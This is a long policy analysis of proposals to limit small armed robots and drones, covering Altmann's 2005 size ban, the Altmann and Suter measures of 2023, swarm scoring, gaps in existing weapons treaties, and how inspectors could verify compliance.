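He also wanted a limit that armies could accept. In 2005 the uncrewed weapons in service, such as torpedoes, cruise missiles and drones, were all more than a metre long or wide, so a limit below one metre would not force anyone to scrap them. The limit also had to be far above microscopic size, so that inspectors could normally judge a machine by eye.

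Altmann proposed a different rule for larger robots, because an observer a few metres away can usually see their weapons. He would have banned all reusable armed vehicles without a crew. He wrote "without crew" instead of "autonomous" because an army could secretly convert a remotely controlled vehicle to work on its own, and he limited the ban to "reusable" vehicles because many armies already had cruise missiles. Unarmed vehicles would face only limits on their number and on where armies could use them, so an army could have an unarmed robot lorry but not a robot the size of a rat. If states refused to give up large armed robots, Altmann would have required a person to make every decision to fire.

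### Exceptions, toys and sensors

Altmann looked for civilian jobs that only a small robot could do and found few. Larger machines could measure pollution or track endangered animals, and fixed sensors could monitor traffic. He would allow exceptions for four uses:

- exploring the Moon, planets and asteroids
- searching damaged or dangerous buildings
- inspecting narrow pipes
- surgery.

The treaty would allow small robots for surgery, pipe inspection, space exploration and use in dangerous buildings, but armed forces could have only the surgical ones. It would limit the number of robots for space exploration and dangerous buildings. Pipe-inspection and surgical robots need neither general mobility nor autonomy, so their makers could restrict what they can do. Altmann suggested limiting their speed, range and autonomy, or requiring an external power source. Licences could also specify a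 robot's purpose, its owner and the number allowed.

Altmann was stricter about toys, because he thought fully capable small robots would cause accidents and invite abuse. Manufacturers would have to limit how toy robots move, sense, act or make decisions, and could not make them smaller than about 20 centimetres. Amateurs could not use robots smaller than the treaty's size limit if the robots could leave the home or laboratory. He expected little resistance from the toy industry, since the robot pets and dolls then on sale were already about that large.

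A rule about mobile machines would not cover a sensor that lies still on the ground. Altmann therefore proposed a companion ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres that transmit information over some distance. It too would apply to both civilians and armed forces, starting at the development stage. Sensors built into larger equipment would remain legal. A camera that a patient swallows could be an exception, since it transmits only about a metre. The ban would cover some existing listening devices, though the police could be exempt.

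Altmann's proposed ban was meant to stop armies from scattering tiny sensors over a battlefield. *Military Nanotechnology* (Forum on Physics & Society, 2006), a physicist's review of Altmann's 2006 book, explains his reasoning. Sensors too small to find could improve targeting so much that the victim of an attack could no longer hit back, which would give both sides a reason to strike first. The reviewer noted that a ban might also block small sensors that could help inspectors check arms-control agreements, but thought Altmann had worded his carefully enough to allow them.

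The sensor ban's civilian part is out of date. Altmann saw little civilian need for such small sensors in 2005, but shops now sell location tags, wireless earphones and health monitors of about this size. A civilian ban today would need so many exceptions that banning only military use would be simpler.

### A different order by 2023

By 2023 the proposal had changed a great deal. Altmann and Suter recommended five measures, ranked by how comprehensive they are:

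1. a ban on weapons that attack autonomously without meaningful human control, whatever their size
2. a ban on swarms of autonomous armed machines, whatever their size
3. limits on armed swarms, for example by the number, size, range and weapons of the machines in them
4. minimum sizes for armed aircraft and missiles
5. ceilings on the number of small armed aircraft and missiles that each state may hold.

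If states could not agree on one measure, they should try for the next.

In 2005, human control was Altmann's fallback for large robots, but it later became the first choice. The size limit, once a general rule for small machines, fell to fourth choice and covered only armed aircraft and missiles. Altmann and Suter's project did not cover small ground and water robots. They left unarmed drones for a separate study and noted that anyone can buy many types.

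The change reflects what armies had acquired in the meantime. When Altmann proposed banning all reusable armed robots, most armed forces had none, and the United States would only have had to stop fitting missiles to its Predator drones. By 2023 both sides in Ukraine were attacking with armed drones every month, and a demand to give them all up would have had little chance of being accepted. This supports Altmann's case for early limits.

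In 2005 Altmann thought nobody could verify human control in practice, though requiring it could still serve as a rule of war. Altmann and Suter's later plan would check human control through secure records that a state could produce after an attack to show that a person had been in control.

The ranking has a weakness, because the measures differ in which weapons they forbid as well as in how strict they are. A ban on autonomous attack would permit a drone five centimetres long that a person steers through a bedroom window to kill someone. A minimum size would forbid that drone but permit a large one that chooses its own targets. States that agreed only to ban autonomous attack would still need a size limit to protect civilians from assassination by small drones.

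### How to score a swarm

To limit swarms, states need a way to compare them. Altmann and Suter took the idea of a "swarm score" from *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), which Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on uncrewed systems, wrote for a US Air Force research centre. Kallenborn defines a swarm as several drones that share an objective and change their behaviour in response to messages from one another. He argues that an armed swarm is a weapon of mass destruction if it moves and chooses targets by itself, because it could kill a great many people and could not yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

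Not every swarm could kill on a mass scale. Ten thousand drones with large bombs would pass any threshold for mass killing, but a swarm with only one lightly armed drone would not. Kallenborn therefore wrote that judging a particular swarm requires a measure that combines the number of drones with the type of weapon. He did not need to work out this measure for his own argument, because other weapons of mass destruction also come in very small sizes, but a treaty that sets numerical limits does need one.

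Altmann and Suter suggested taking into account the number of drones, their sizes, weapons and range, and the capacity to transport them to the target area. They left the details to later research. The simplest formula would multiply the number of drones of each type, n, by a weight for that type, w, and add the results:

score = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …

Choosing the weights is the hard part. If each drone is weighted by its payload, a thousand small drones that carry 6 grams of explosive each score 6 kilograms in total. The Comandor, a Ukrainian drone 1.5 metres across, can carry 50 kilograms, so one Comandor would score about eight times as much as the whole swarm. This makes sense for an attack on a building, but the thousand drones could each kill a different person. If every drone counts as one instead, the swarm scores a thousand times as much as the Comandor, which makes sense for attacks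 on people but not on buildings.

It is also hard to say where one swarm ends and another begins. Drones can be miles apart and still form a swarm, because communication is what links them. An army could store its drones in small groups and link them by software just before an attack. Some drones in a swarm may serve only as scouts, radio relays or decoys. They carry no weapons but make the armed drones more effective, so the treaty would have to specify whether they count.

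A limit on swarms would also miss large groups of drones that do not communicate with each other, which Kallenborn calls "drones en masse." In January 2018, attackers sent 13 bomb-carrying drones made of plywood and tape against two Russian bases in Syria. A bigger attack of this kind could do great damage without breaking a rule that applies only to swarms. A limit on the total number of armed drones would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict drones that a state never meant to use together.

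Limits on swarms are no longer purely preventive. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, Israel in May 2021 became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat.

### What each size threshold would remove

Altmann and Suter proposed three possible minimum sizes for armed aircraft and missiles, from the strictest to the easiest to accept. Size means wingspan, length or overall rotor diameter for aircraft, and diameter for missiles. They compared these minimums with their project's databases, which in 2021 listed 152 types of aircraft below 2 metres, 24 of them armed, and 50 types of missile below 69 millimetres.

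| Minimum size for armed aircraft | Listed types it would remove | Minimum diameter for missiles | Listed types it would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | All 24 armed types, 19 of them deployed or on sale | 69 mm | All 50, at least 45 of them deployed or on sale |
| 0.2 m | None | 40 mm | At least 8 deployed types |
| 0.1 m | None | 20 mm | Aimed at pencil-sized missiles |

The two-metre threshold would ban weapons that armies value. By January 2023 the United States had sent Ukraine more than 700 Switchblade drones, which have wingspans of 0.69 or about 1.8 metres depending on the model. Russia was using the Lancet, with a wingspan of about a metre. Both sides would lose these weapons, but Russia could keep its Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which is more destructive and has a wingspan of 2.5 metres.

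Altmann and Suter accept that larger drones are a greater danger to international security. They argue for a minimum size because small weapons are easier to move and hide, and therefore easier for terrorists to obtain and use.

A threshold of 0.2 metres would be much easier to accept because no listed armed drone is that small, so the limit would be purely preventive. A limit on missiles would be harder to accept because armies already have several types below 40 millimetres, some of them recent. The lowest thresholds, 0.1 metres and 20 millimetres, would stop insect-sized armed drones and pencil-sized missiles, but Altmann and Suter thought they would do little to limit what terrorists can do.

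The 2023 missile limits would forbid more than Altmann's 2005 proposal, including missiles that armies already have. The 2005 proposal set a minimum length of 0.2 to 0.5 metres. Existing small missiles are about 15 times as long as they are wide, so this corresponds to a minimum diameter of roughly 13 to 33 millimetres, compared with the 2023 thresholds of 40 and 69 millimetres.

The databases are incomplete. According to TU Dortmund University's *Databases of Small and Very Small Aircraft and Missiles*, the researchers used only public sources, so secret projects are missing. *Survey of the Status of Small Armed and Unarmed Uninhabited Aircraft* (Pilch, Altmann and Suter, 2021) also excludes hobby aircraft. The aircraft list was last updated in May 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its 24 armed types therefore understate how many armed drones a two-metre threshold would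 affect today. The list also counts types, not individual drones, so a drone that exists in thousands counts the same as a prototype.

### Three machines under each proposal

The table below shows how the proposals differ when applied to an unarmed hobby quadcopter 38 centimetres across (the size of DJI's Mavic), a civilian pipe-inspection robot 10 centimetres long, and a single armed drone the size of an insect.

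| Proposal | Hobby quadcopter | Pipe-inspection robot | Insect-sized armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard's peaceful-uses draft | Allowed | Allowed | Banned only if it counts as nanotechnological |
| Howard's prohibition draft | Nobody could make a modern processor for it | Nobody could make a modern processor for it | Nobody could make a modern processor for it |
| Altmann's 2005 rule | Allowed with a 0.2 m limit; restricted with a 0.5 m limit | Allowed as a controlled exception | Banned |
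| 2023 ban on autonomous attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if a person controls the attack |
| 2023 swarm bans or limits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed on its own |
| 2023 minimum sizes | Allowed | Allowed | Banned at every threshold |
| 2023 ceilings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed up to the ceiling |

If Altmann's 2005 size limit were set at 0.2 metres, anyone could fly the quadcopter. If it were set at 0.5 metres, manufacturers could sell the quadcopter only with reduced abilities, and amateurs could not fly a fully capable one outdoors. The 0.5-metre limit would end much of the present market for camera drones, which hardly existed when Altmann wrote. Some useful machines, such as the 9-centimetre Crazyflie, are too small even for the 0.2-metre limit.

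Rules about armed drones do not cover a commercial quadcopter until somebody attaches a weapon to it. In Ukraine, people have fitted Mavics and other commercial drones with small explosive charges to drop on the enemy. A converted Mavic would violate a two-metre minimum size for armed drones but not a 0.2-metre one. Altmann and Suter suggested that numerical limits on small drones could also address these conversions. But a limit on armed drones does little if an army can keep thousands of unarmed ones and convert them in wartime, and a limit on all small drones would have to include civilian ones.

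Altmann would allow the pipe-inspection robot, but it poses a problem for the 2005 rule. An inspector can see that a robot depends on a power cable and cannot go far without it. If the licence instead limits how much the robot may do by itself, the inspector has to examine its software, and Altmann chose size and mobility as criteria to avoid that. The safest exceptions therefore rely on physical limits. The military exception is also so narrow that a navy could not use such a robot to inspect its own ships' pipes.

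The insect-sized drone is the clearest case for a size limit. A ban on autonomous attack would still allow such a drone if a person controlled it, though it would be harder to design because the radio link would use a lot of power. A minimum size would forbid the drone even with a person in control.

Only Altmann's 2005 rule would clearly forbid an unarmed version of the same drone. Under the 2023 measures, an army could legally develop and mass-produce an insect-sized spy drone that flies indoors and recognises faces. Turning it into the forbidden weapon would take little more than adding a small explosive charge.

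## Do existing treaties already cover such weapons?

Existing weapons treaties cover only some small combat robots, because most define weapons by how they injure people and few limit their size. Nearly every country has accepted strict bans that cover a tiny robot carrying poison or germs, but those bans mostly do not cover the same robot carrying a bullet or a gram of explosive.

### Machines that act like poison

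The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, regardless of its origin or how it is made, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The ban also covers munitions and devices designed to do harm by releasing such a chemical. It exempts chemicals meant for peaceful purposes such as medicine, as long as the types and quantities fit the purpose.

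Existing treaties clearly cover some of these weapons. Wallach (2009), then a judge on the US Court of International Trade, points out in *A Tiny Problem with Huge Implications* that nanoparticles of a nerve agent are still a nerve agent. Cancer researchers already use nanoscale carriers to bring drugs to particular cells, and a similar carrier loaded with nerve agent would be a banned device. By the same reasoning, a robot designed to kill a sleeping person by injecting poison, one of the dangers Altmann described, would be a chemical weapon at any size.

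A machine that acts like a poison is hard to classify under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2005 the US Army's Environmental Policy Institute described an imaginary ambush in which attackers throw canisters at a column of soldiers. The soldiers twitch, salivate and die as if from nerve gas, even in full protective clothing, but their chemical detectors detect nothing and the antidotes fail. Ordinary nerve agents block cholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a signalling chemical between nerves and muscles. Without the enzyme the muscles cannot relax, and the victim suffocates. The institute imagined a nanoscale material that would have the same effect, and recommended finding out whether such "nanomachines" would be chemical weapons under the convention. Wallach calls them "nanomimics".

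Whether a machine's action counts as chemical depends on how it does its damage. Many poisons and drugs work by fitting into an enzyme and blocking it, so a machine that did the same would have a chemical action in the ordinary sense. A machine that tore cells open would be harder to classify, and one that killed them with heat or an electric current would be harder still. Altmann raised this doubt in 2005 and proposed that member states agree to interpret chemical action as including any damage that an agent smaller than a cell does to life processes inside cells.

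That interpretation would cover mechanical, electrical and thermal attacks, but only those by very small machines. An animal cell is between 2 and 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. A robot a tenth of a millimetre long that cut through tissue would be too big to be covered unless it also carried a poison.

### Artificial germs and hybrids

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", unless the type and quantity have a peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and means of delivery designed to use these agents or toxins. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspection system.

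The Biological Weapons Convention clearly covers engineered viruses. Several experts told Wallach that, for the foreseeable future, only such viruses could behave like the machines in the army's scenario. If they are right, the convention already bans the most realistic version of those machines.

Altmann was less sure about organisms that are part living and part technical, artificial microbes, and nanomachines with nothing biological in them. He proposed a second interpretation, in which the biological convention would cover any microscopic system that can enter the body, even a partly or wholly artificial one. An insect fitted with electronic controls would still be outside the convention, because it is neither microscopic nor a germ, but if it carried a germ or a toxin, it would be a banned means of delivery.

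Altmann suggested that states could adopt these interpretations at the next review conferences, in 2006 for the biological convention and 2008 for the chemical one. The 2006 conference partly did so. It declared that the ban covers all biological agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered", together with their components, and that it applies to developments in every relevant field of science. The ban therefore covers artificial microbes and probably hybrids based on a living microbe. A government could still deny that a purely mechanical device, though artificial, is a biological agent.

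The chemical interpretation seems to have made no progress. After the 2008 conference, Wallach still suggested new wording for the chemical convention. *Nanoweapons* (2017), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, still listed clarifying both conventions among the proposals for action.

### The dispute over "analogous" devices

Wallach thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 makes such clarifications unnecessary. It bans poisonous and asphyxiating gases in warfare, and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". If a nanomimic is an analogous device, the Protocol covers it whether or not its action is chemical.

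Wallach argues that "analogous devices" means weapons that work like poison gas, and not merely the shells or cylinders that release it. The drafters took the wording from the Treaty of Versailles, and they knew from the First World War that fine particles could pass through masks that stopped gas. When they wanted to ban delivery devices, they named them separately, as several post-war treaties did with flamethrowers.

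He then argues that both later conventions incorporate the protocol, and that international law requires states to interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose. In his view, a state would be acting in bad faith if it built a machine to do exactly what a banned poison does and then argued that the machine was not a chemical.

Robert Pinson had taken the opposite view in a 2004 law article. He argued that the word "chemical" is so vague that any country could claim nanotechnology is not chemical, and that the biological convention seems to deal only with organisms. He therefore wanted a new treaty. Wallach objects that Pinson overlooked the reference to "analogous devices" in the Geneva Protocol, but Wallach's own examples show that governments look for loopholes. Germany argued that the rules in force in 1915 did not cover gas released from cylinders. The United States, which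 had not yet ratified the Geneva Protocol, relied on the French version of its text to defend the use of tear gas in Vietnam.

Wallach's argument is stronger for using nanomimics in war than for making and storing them, which the Geneva Protocol does not forbid. A clause in the biological convention preserves what states promised in the protocol, but it does not obviously add "analogous devices" to the things that states may not possess. Wallach also hedges by drafting extra wording that he calls "superfluous", which would add "equivalents including any analogous devices" to the definitions in both conventions.

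The even older 1907 Hague Convention forbids poison and poisoned weapons. Article 36 reports an argument that this rule could apply to nanorobots that injure cells without any biochemical action. In 1996, however, the International Court of Justice read the rule as covering only weapons whose "prime or even exclusive effect" is to poison. Neither rule would apply to a robot that shoots people, since a bullet is not a poison or anything analogous to a gas.

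### Mines, booby-traps and exploding bullets

Some rules on conventional weapons come closer to covering small robots. Altmann reads the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as excluding robots that move, because it defines a mine as a munition "to be placed" on or near the ground or another surface and set off when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it.

A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines booby-traps more broadly, as devices designed to kill or injure that work unexpectedly when someone approaches an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. Wallach argues that breathing is an apparently safe act, so a nanomimic that people inhale could qualify. A robot hidden in a lamp and set to explode when somebody switches on the lamp would qualify more easily, but a robot that seeks out its victim would not. The protocol permits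 booby-traps within limits, such as a rule against directing them at civilians.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 forbids explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Read literally, it would outlaw explosive versions of the 25-gram and 200-gram missiles in Altmann and Suter's calculations. But armies have long used explosive shells and grenades under 400 grams, and lawyers now usually treat the rule as a ban on shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body. A drone that explodes beside a person's head would probably not break this modern version. Article 36 raises the question of whether miniature missiles would break the rule but doesn't answer it.

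### When a tiny drone counts as a combat aircraft

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the main weapons that armies would need for a surprise attack. It allowed 6,800 combat aircraft for each of two groups of states, built around NATO and the Soviet bloc. Altmann and Suter noted that its definitions set a minimum weight for tanks but not for combat aircraft or helicopters, and that none of them mentions a crew. An armed drone weighing a few grams would therefore use up as much of a country's allowance as a fighter jet.

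The table applies the definitions to a hypothetical armed machine 5 centimetres long. It includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their weapons exports and imports.

| Category | Minimum in the definition | Would the small machine count? |
|---|---|---|
| European treaty: battle tank | 16.5 tonnes | No |
| European treaty: heavy armament combat vehicle | 6 tonnes and a 75 mm gun | No |
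| European treaty: combat aircraft or helicopter | None | Yes |
| European treaty: missile | Missiles not covered | No |
| UN Register: combat aircraft, armed drone or attack helicopter | None | Yes, if a state exports or imports it |
| UN Register: missile | Range of 25 km, with an exception for portable anti-aircraft missiles | No |

A flying robot would thus count in full under the treaty, while a crawling robot with the same weapon would not count. Altmann and Suter doubted that armed forces would accept such a rule for drones. They expected large numbers of small armed drones to endanger the treaty, or any successor, unless states changed the definitions. Altmann had earlier pointed out gaps in the coverage of ground weapons, such as a walking combat robot the size of a person, and proposed new categories with their own limits.

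The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe no longer limits the armies that matter most. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, stopped taking part completely in 2015 and formally withdrew in November 2023, after which NATO members suspended the treaty too. Even if it were revived, it would apply only in Europe.

The UN Register applies worldwide but sets no limits on weapons. Its 25-kilometre minimum range excludes every small missile in Altmann and Suter's database, except any that armies use as portable anti-aircraft weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess risks before exporting weapons, but it relies on the same definitions. Neither agreement limits what a country builds for its own army, and neither does any system of export controls.

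### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Kobi Leins, a legal scholar who wrote a book on the military use of nanomaterials, considers this duty central. In an interview, Carnegie Council's *New War Technologies & International Law* (2022), she recalled hearing repeatedly at conferences that no law applied to the new technologies. Her answer was that "there is law", and in her book she works through three examples as a reviewer would have to.

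She also described why the work is difficult. Reviewers learned their methods on guns and bullets, whose effects they can see and measure, but they now have to judge materials that are invisible, may stay in the body permanently, or have reversible effects. In an earlier article, Leins (2017) wrote that each technology needs its own approach and that it was still unclear when and how reviews should take place.

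Article 36 is more doubtful that reviews work. It notes that many states do not carry them out properly and that scientists have no internationally agreed methods for measuring the risks of nanomaterials. It also worries that some weapons will fall outside every treaty because nanotechnology blurs the line between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It wants governments to tell each other how they interpret the existing rules and to work with the bodies behind the chemical and biological conventions so that each weapon comes under the treaty that fits its effects.

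Most of these difficulties concern materials. A small robot with an explosive charge is much easier to review, because the effects of explosives are already understood, and it might well pass. Nasu, a specialist in the law of war, expects that miniature weapons could be precise enough to harm few or no civilians, which a reviewer would count in the robot's favour. Altmann wants a ban mainly because such robots could make a surprise attack more tempting, start an arms race or reach assassins, but the reviewer does not have to consider these risks.

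### The robot with an ordinary charge

Wallach concludes that a new treaty is unnecessary and would waste time and effort. Nasu and Faunce (2010), in *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry*, find that no specific international rules cover nano-weapons comprehensively. The two conclusions are compatible, because Wallach considered only substitutes for chemical and biological weapons, while Nasu and Faunce considered every device that uses nanotechnology to harm people. Wallach is probably right that states need at most a clarification for such substitutes, but his argument does not extend to weapons that injure people in ordinary ways.

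Existing treaties allow a state to develop, test and store millions of armed robots 3 centimetres long that kill with a gram of explosive or a small projectile. Such a robot contains no poison or germ, so the bans on chemical and biological weapons do not cover it. The rules on mines and booby-traps do not cover it either if it moves and hunts for its target. The talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, would affect it only if it chose its own targets.

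The law does restrict how soldiers use the robot. They may not aim it at civilians, and they must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants. Altmann and Suter found that small armed drones raise much the same legal problems as large ones, and that the danger lies mainly in how people use them. Outside war, a government agent who kills someone with the robot commits murder, as with a pistol. But these rules apply to the act of killing, and investigators might never find out who sent the robot. Altmann's 2005 size limit would forbid states to develop such a robot at all, and the minimum sizes proposed in 2023 would do the same if the robot flies.

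## How would inspectors find small robots?

Inspectors could usually recognise a forbidden small robot if they saw one. Finding one would be much harder, because a government could store a million in a space the size of a wardrobe. The main inspection plan, which Altmann set out in 2005, deals well with recognising robots, but he did not estimate how many visits inspectors would need to find them.

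### Altmann's inspection scheme

Under Altmann's plan, inspectors would visit military bases and training grounds, along with the institutes and companies that research, develop and test robots. They would examine equipment at close range and watch people use it. Because his rule depends on size and mobility, they would not have to find a weapon inside a machine or read its software.

Altmann expected the naked eye to be enough until robots smaller than about a millimetre became practical. But he wanted inspectors to have the right to carry portable microscopes from the start, so that they might detect such machines as soon as they appeared. These would be optical microscopes and perhaps scanning-probe microscopes, which trace a surface with a very fine tip.

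A microscope can identify a suspicious speck but is too slow to search a room. If each view through an optical microscope covers a square 5 millimetres on a side, a bench top of one square metre takes 40,000 views, or about eleven hours at one view a second. A scanning-probe microscope might cover a square a tenth of a millimetre on a side, so the same bench would take 100 million scans. Inspectors looking for microscopic robots would need to know where to look before using a microscope.

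Most exceptions to Altmann's rule are for civilian uses such as pipe inspection and surgery, so inspectors would need access to industry as well as armed forces. They would also visit police agencies, which might want small robots to search for contraband or watch suspects.

Inspectors would also visit biology laboratories, because the ban covers insects and other small animals fitted with electronic controls. Their job might be hardest there, because Altmann's rule allows research but forbids development, and a biologist who wires up a beetle to study how it flies may use the same bench and electrodes as an engineer who wants to steer it through a window.

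Altmann also wanted inspectors to follow public life and the media. This costs little and covers places they would never visit. An advertisement, a conference paper or a video posted by a soldier could lead them to a site they had no other reason to inspect.

Altmann and Suter kept most of this scheme in 2023 and added demonstrations of new weapon types, exchanges of data and the observation of manoeuvres. But the limits they proposed would give inspectors more to do at each site. Inspectors would have to check small drones for weapons if unarmed ones are legal, and count the armed ones if each state may hold a certain number.

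### Why satellites help so little

During the Cold War, states checked compliance with many arms treaties using "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other equipment that a country can use without entering another's territory. Satellite images let a country count missile silos, and tanks when they are in the open. Altmann expected such methods to also help with large armed robots, because their weapons are visible from the outside.

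A ban on nuclear explosions is unusually easy to monitor from far away. Altmann and Suter point out that the blasts are big enough for a worldwide network to detect them by their tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces, with on-site inspections to support it.

Small robots would be hard to detect from a distance. In a satellite picture with pixels 30 centimetres across, 900 robots of one square centimetre each could fit within a single pixel, and a roof would hide them completely. The satellite might reveal a new building or a fenced test range, but not whether the people inside make weapons or phone cameras. Listening for radio signals would work only while the robots were transmitting, and a robot that operates without a link to its operator may transmit nothing.

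### A million robots in a cubic metre

A cubic metre holds a million robots that each fit inside a one-centimetre cube. If they are about as dense as water, they weigh about a tonne, and one lorry could carry them. A standard 20-foot shipping container, with roughly 33 cubic metres of space, would hold about 33 million. If each robot fit inside a one-millimetre cube, a cubic metre would hold a billion.

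Today's machines take up far more room. The Crazyflie quadcopter measures about 9 by 9 by 3 centimetres, so a cubic metre would hold only around 4,000 of them. Inspectors who overlooked one cupboard of that size could still miss thousands of robots.

A store of small robots is also easy to move. An army that learns of an inspection could send a cubic metre of boxes to another town in an hour, but it could not quickly empty a missile silo or drive away a hundred tanks unnoticed. One person could carry out 10,000 one-centimetre robots in a ten-litre bag.

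### How many visits would it take?

Suppose that a country has N sites where it could hide robots, that k of them actually hold some, and that inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one violating site is

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance of missing every violating site: the number of ways to choose n sites from the innocent ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all of them. When k is small compared with N, P is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

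The figures below are illustrative. They assume 10,000 possible sites and inspectors who always find the robots if they visit the right place.

| Violating sites | Chance that 500 visits find at least one | Visits for a 50% chance | Visits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 40% | about 670 | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 99% | about 70 | about 300 |

The number of sites inspectors would need to visit depends heavily on how many are in violation. A few hundred random visits would very probably expose a programme spread over a hundred sites, but inspectors would have to search almost the whole country to be reasonably sure of finding a single store of robots.

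Inspectors would also miss things. If an inspector at the right site has only an even chance of noticing the robots, 500 visits have about a 22% chance of finding at least one of ten stores, compared with 40% for perfect inspectors. Repeating the inspections helps if the robots stay where they are. With perfect inspectors and a new random sample of 500 sites each year, the chance of finding at least one of ten stores reaches 92% after five years, but only 23% if there is a single store.

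A sensible inspectorate would target at least some of its visits. If intelligence reports showed that the ten stores were among 500 sites, visiting about 130 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one store. A whistleblower who named the right building would reduce the search to a single visit, provided the inspectors arrived before the robots left.

Once a state has declared every place where it may legally keep small robots, a robot found anywhere else is a violation, and inspectors do not have to prove what it was for. They can also compare the declaration with purchases and staff records. But a false declaration may lead them to spend their time on the declared sites while the robots are elsewhere.

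### An army's stock and an assassin's robot

No practical number of visits would let inspectors find every forbidden robot. American officials defending arms treaties in the 1980s used an easier standard, that inspectors should be able to detect a violation big enough to matter militarily, early enough for the other side to respond. By that standard, a treaty could still be useful if inspectors missed one hidden box of robots.

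An army would find this standard hard to evade with today's or near-future robots. A million robots may fit in a cubic metre, but the army also needs engineers to design them, factories to build them, ranges to test them on and soldiers trained to use them. It has to distribute them to bases, keep their batteries working and replace those that fail. All this raises the number of violating sites towards the bottom row of the table, which is a good reason for Altmann to include training grounds and test sites.

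A large programme also involves many people who might talk. If each person independently has a 1% chance of informing inspectors in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 5% for a programme of five people, 63% for one of 100, and 99% for one of 500. These figures are illustrative too, and in a country that executes informers, each person's chance of informing might be far below 1%.

Molecular manufacturing would weaken this reasoning, because a state with a nanofactory might need few workers and could wait until a crisis to build its weapons, leaving no stockpile for inspectors to find beforehand. A limit on finished weapons would then give little warning, so inspectors would have to examine the means of making them.

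An assassin needs only one robot and a room to keep it in. The robot could be in any home, garage or hotel room in the country, rather than in one of 10,000 bases, factories and laboratories, and treaty inspectors could not hope to search them all. Police would have to find the assassin, and a treaty would help mainly by closing the military programmes that might otherwise supply the robot.

A state's secret service would need fewer robots and people than an army but more than a lone killer. It might want only a few dozen robots for assassinations, and it already employs a small staff used to keeping secrets. Altmann conceded that his proposed ban on tiny sensors would not stop intelligence services from using them covertly, but he thought it could probably prevent armed forces from using them widely. The same is likely to be true of a ban on small robots.

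### What chemical inspectors can and cannot find

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful working precedent because its inspections also cover ordinary industry. Each year, member states declare what their chemical plants have done with certain chemicals. The declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. The OPCW (2026) lists 66 states with activities to declare for 2025.

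Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. According to UK government guidance (2016), they check that a plant's declaration is accurate and that its activities match it. The visits are also meant to build confidence and deter cheating. The American Chemical Society put the number of inspectors at around 100, and the OPCW plans about 240 industry inspections in a normal year. At that rate, the 2,600 visits in the example above would take almost eleven years.

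Inspectors on a routine industry visit go to a declared plant, so they cannot find a secret one somewhere else. The convention provides for challenge inspections for that purpose. According to a summary of the rules by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, a member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any facility or location in another member state, but only to resolve a question about compliance. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

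By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), the disarmament specialist Paul Walker asked why the United States had not requested one before the American-led missile strike on Syria in April 2018, if it knew enough about Syria's chemical sites to choose targets.

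Governments have reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The request may reveal what their spies know, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. States have often settled smaller matters more quietly. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had successfully handled a range of lapses through methods including informal clarification and technical assistance.

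The timetable for a challenge inspection would also help someone hide robots. The convention's verification annex, published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The state may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so five days can pass between the notice and their entry. Inspectors can check goods vehicles leaving the site during the wait, but not people or private cars.

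This delay does less harm to chemical inspections, because poisons and their breakdown products can cling to walls, soil and equipment after the weapons have gone. Large chemical attacks also need large quantities. Altmann and Suter estimate that contaminating a significant area takes hundreds of kilograms of agent, and that older artillery shells held only 3 or 6 kilograms each. A small number of robots could matter more than a small amount of agent, and they might leave only traces of explosive, which any army base could have for other reasons.

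### Twelve years in Syria

Syria shows how long a government can hide even large weapons from experienced inspectors. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) came to suspect about 100 more locations, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. From 2014 on, the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete (UN Geneva, 2026).

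Inspectors made a breakthrough only after Bashar al-Assad lost power. The new government arranged 32 visits for them and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

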